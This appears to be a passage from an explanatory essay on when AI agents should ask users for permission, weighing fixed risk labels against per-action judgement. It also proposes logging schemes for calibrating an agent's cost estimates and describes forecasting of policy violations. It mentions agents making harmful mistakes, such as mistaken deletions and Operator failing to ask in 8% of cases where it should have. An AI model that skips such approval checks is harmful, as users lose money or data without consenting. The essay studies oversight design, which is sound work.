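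Factors other than size also affect which incidents get reported. Stories spread more easily when the agent "confesses" or the victim is well known, and some turn out not to involve an agent at all, as seems to be true of the deleted Swedish television series. Large losses can also go unreported, because a company that paid the wrong supplier may prefer to keep quiet, and nobody can report a mistake they never noticed. The average cost of reported incidents is therefore probably higher than the true average, but there may still be more expensive mistakes than reports show.

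Researchers face the same shortage of systematic data. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) notes that reports of agents causing harm in response to harmless requests have often been anecdotal. It gives the example of setting up a restricted user account on a computer, where even a small mistake could make the system insecure. An anecdote can show that such a mistake is possible and how its effects might spread. That gives an agent reason to check whether a backup sits on the volume it is about to delete, but no way to estimate how often that happens.

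### Fixed labels or judgement in each case

If an agent's judgement is unproven, people could decide in advance which tools require permission. OpenAI took roughly this approach with Operator, sorting tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed. Operator had to refuse banking transactions and ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. On some websites, including email services, it paused whenever the user stopped watching.

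The strongest argument for fixed labels is that they don't depend on the agent understanding the request. An agent that misreads "archive the old project" as an instruction to delete it will also assume that nobody needs the files, so the same misreading will make it underestimate the cost of deleting them. A rule that every permanent deletion needs approval still works, because it applies whatever the agent believes. People can also test such a rule once and rely on the result, whereas an agent's judgement may vary from one run to the next.

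However, the same tool can send a thank-you note or a customer list, and no single cost label suits both. If the label reflects the worst case, the agent asks constantly, and users who face dozens of harmless questions a day stop reading them. If it reflects the typical case, the agent sends the customer list without asking. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, closing a tab lost everything or nothing, depending on how the page saved its text. An agent that judges each action can take such details into account because it sees the message or the page.

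Whether an agent should ask the user about every message or only the risky-looking ones depends on how well it can judge the risk. Suppose an agent sends 100 messages a day, and one in 1,000 contains a mistake that would cost $400, for an expected loss of $40 a day. Asking about every message takes 20 seconds each, or about $17 of the user's time per day at $30 an hour. Asking about only the ten riskiest-looking messages takes less than $2 of the user's time. If users catch every mistake they see, asking selectively is cheaper overall as long as those ten messages include more than about 63% of the mistakes. Misreadings make that share harder to reach, because a message based on a misreading looks right to the agent that wrote it.

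The two approaches can be combined so that the label sets a minimum level of caution and the agent can use its judgement to be more careful, but not less. To lower the minimum, the system would need a fact it can verify without interpreting the request, such as a recipient inside the company or a backup it has tested.

Waghmare and Sufi lower their labels in a similar way, using rules about the exact form of a command. They warn against rules that are too loose, because a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data but can call a function that changes something. Their program applied its rules as written in all 738 checks, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks don't show that the rules are right.

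Even fixed rules leave some room for judgement about when they apply. Operator failed to ask in 8% of the cases where it should have. Ordinary code can recognise a call to a payment tool every time, but an agent that clicks through websites has to work out that a button marked "Continue" completes a purchase.

### What a calibrated estimate would need

An agent's cost estimates are calibrated if, for each predicted amount, the actual losses average about that amount. For example, actions that the agent expects to cost $2 in errors should lose about $2 on average. Checking this requires a record of each action's predicted cost and its eventual loss.

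| What to record | When | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost, with the probabilities and amounts behind it | Before the action | Everything below |
| What the user meant | Afterwards, by asking | The chance of a misreading |
| Actual loss, including other people's | Once the effects are known | Stakes and blast radius |
| Time to notice | When someone recognises the mistake | The chance of undoing it in time |
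| Repair effort, and whether the repair worked | After the repair | Reversibility and the cost of undoing |

The separate entries matter because a total can be wrong for several reasons. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages and predicts that 1% will be based on misreadings, at an average cost of $40 each, for a total of $4,000. The actual total is $9,000. The log shows 100 misreadings, as predicted, but an average cost of $90, because users took a day to notice them instead of ten minutes. The agent should revise its estimate of how quickly users notice, but not its estimate of how often it misreads. Without the log, it might start asking for clarification on twice as many messages.

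The record has to include actions that went well, because a collection of mistakes alone can show how much harm each one did but not how likely mistakes are. It also has to include mistakes that nobody noticed, which means reviewing a random sample of actions with the user, even if no one has complained.

Predictions also can't be checked when the agent asks before a potentially harmful action and the user stops it, because the loss never happens. The remaining data come mainly from actions that the agent expected to do little harm. A developer could carry out the blocked action in a copy of the system and count the records it changes. That would test the predicted blast radius, but it wouldn't show how a client would have reacted to an email.

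Estimating how often an agent misreads requests takes a lot of data when misreadings are rare. With 100 observed misreadings, the estimated rate has a margin of error of about 20% either way. Collecting that many takes about 10,000 actions if one in 100 is a misreading and 100,000 if it is one in 1,000. The average loss takes even more data to estimate if a few large losses make up most of it. A single user won't produce enough data, and a developer with millions of users would need to know what each of them lost, which many would rather not share.

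OpenAI has tried to forecast a related quantity, how often a model will break its content rules. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted the violations. It forecast, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. To test the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real record. The simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2, a small error for such rare events.

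That was a test on a model already in use, though, not a check of a forecast made before release. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but couldn't fairly compare them with what happened, because it had since changed its method. Anyone calibrating cost estimates should therefore keep the old method running until the results are in.

A developer could adapt the exercise by replaying old requests with a new agent and counting how often it misreads them. This would give a better estimate of the chance of a misreading than 100 invented prompts. But the old records cover only what happened after the old agent acted. If the new agent pays a different Sarah, the records can't show how long the user would have taken to notice or whether that Sarah would have returned the money.
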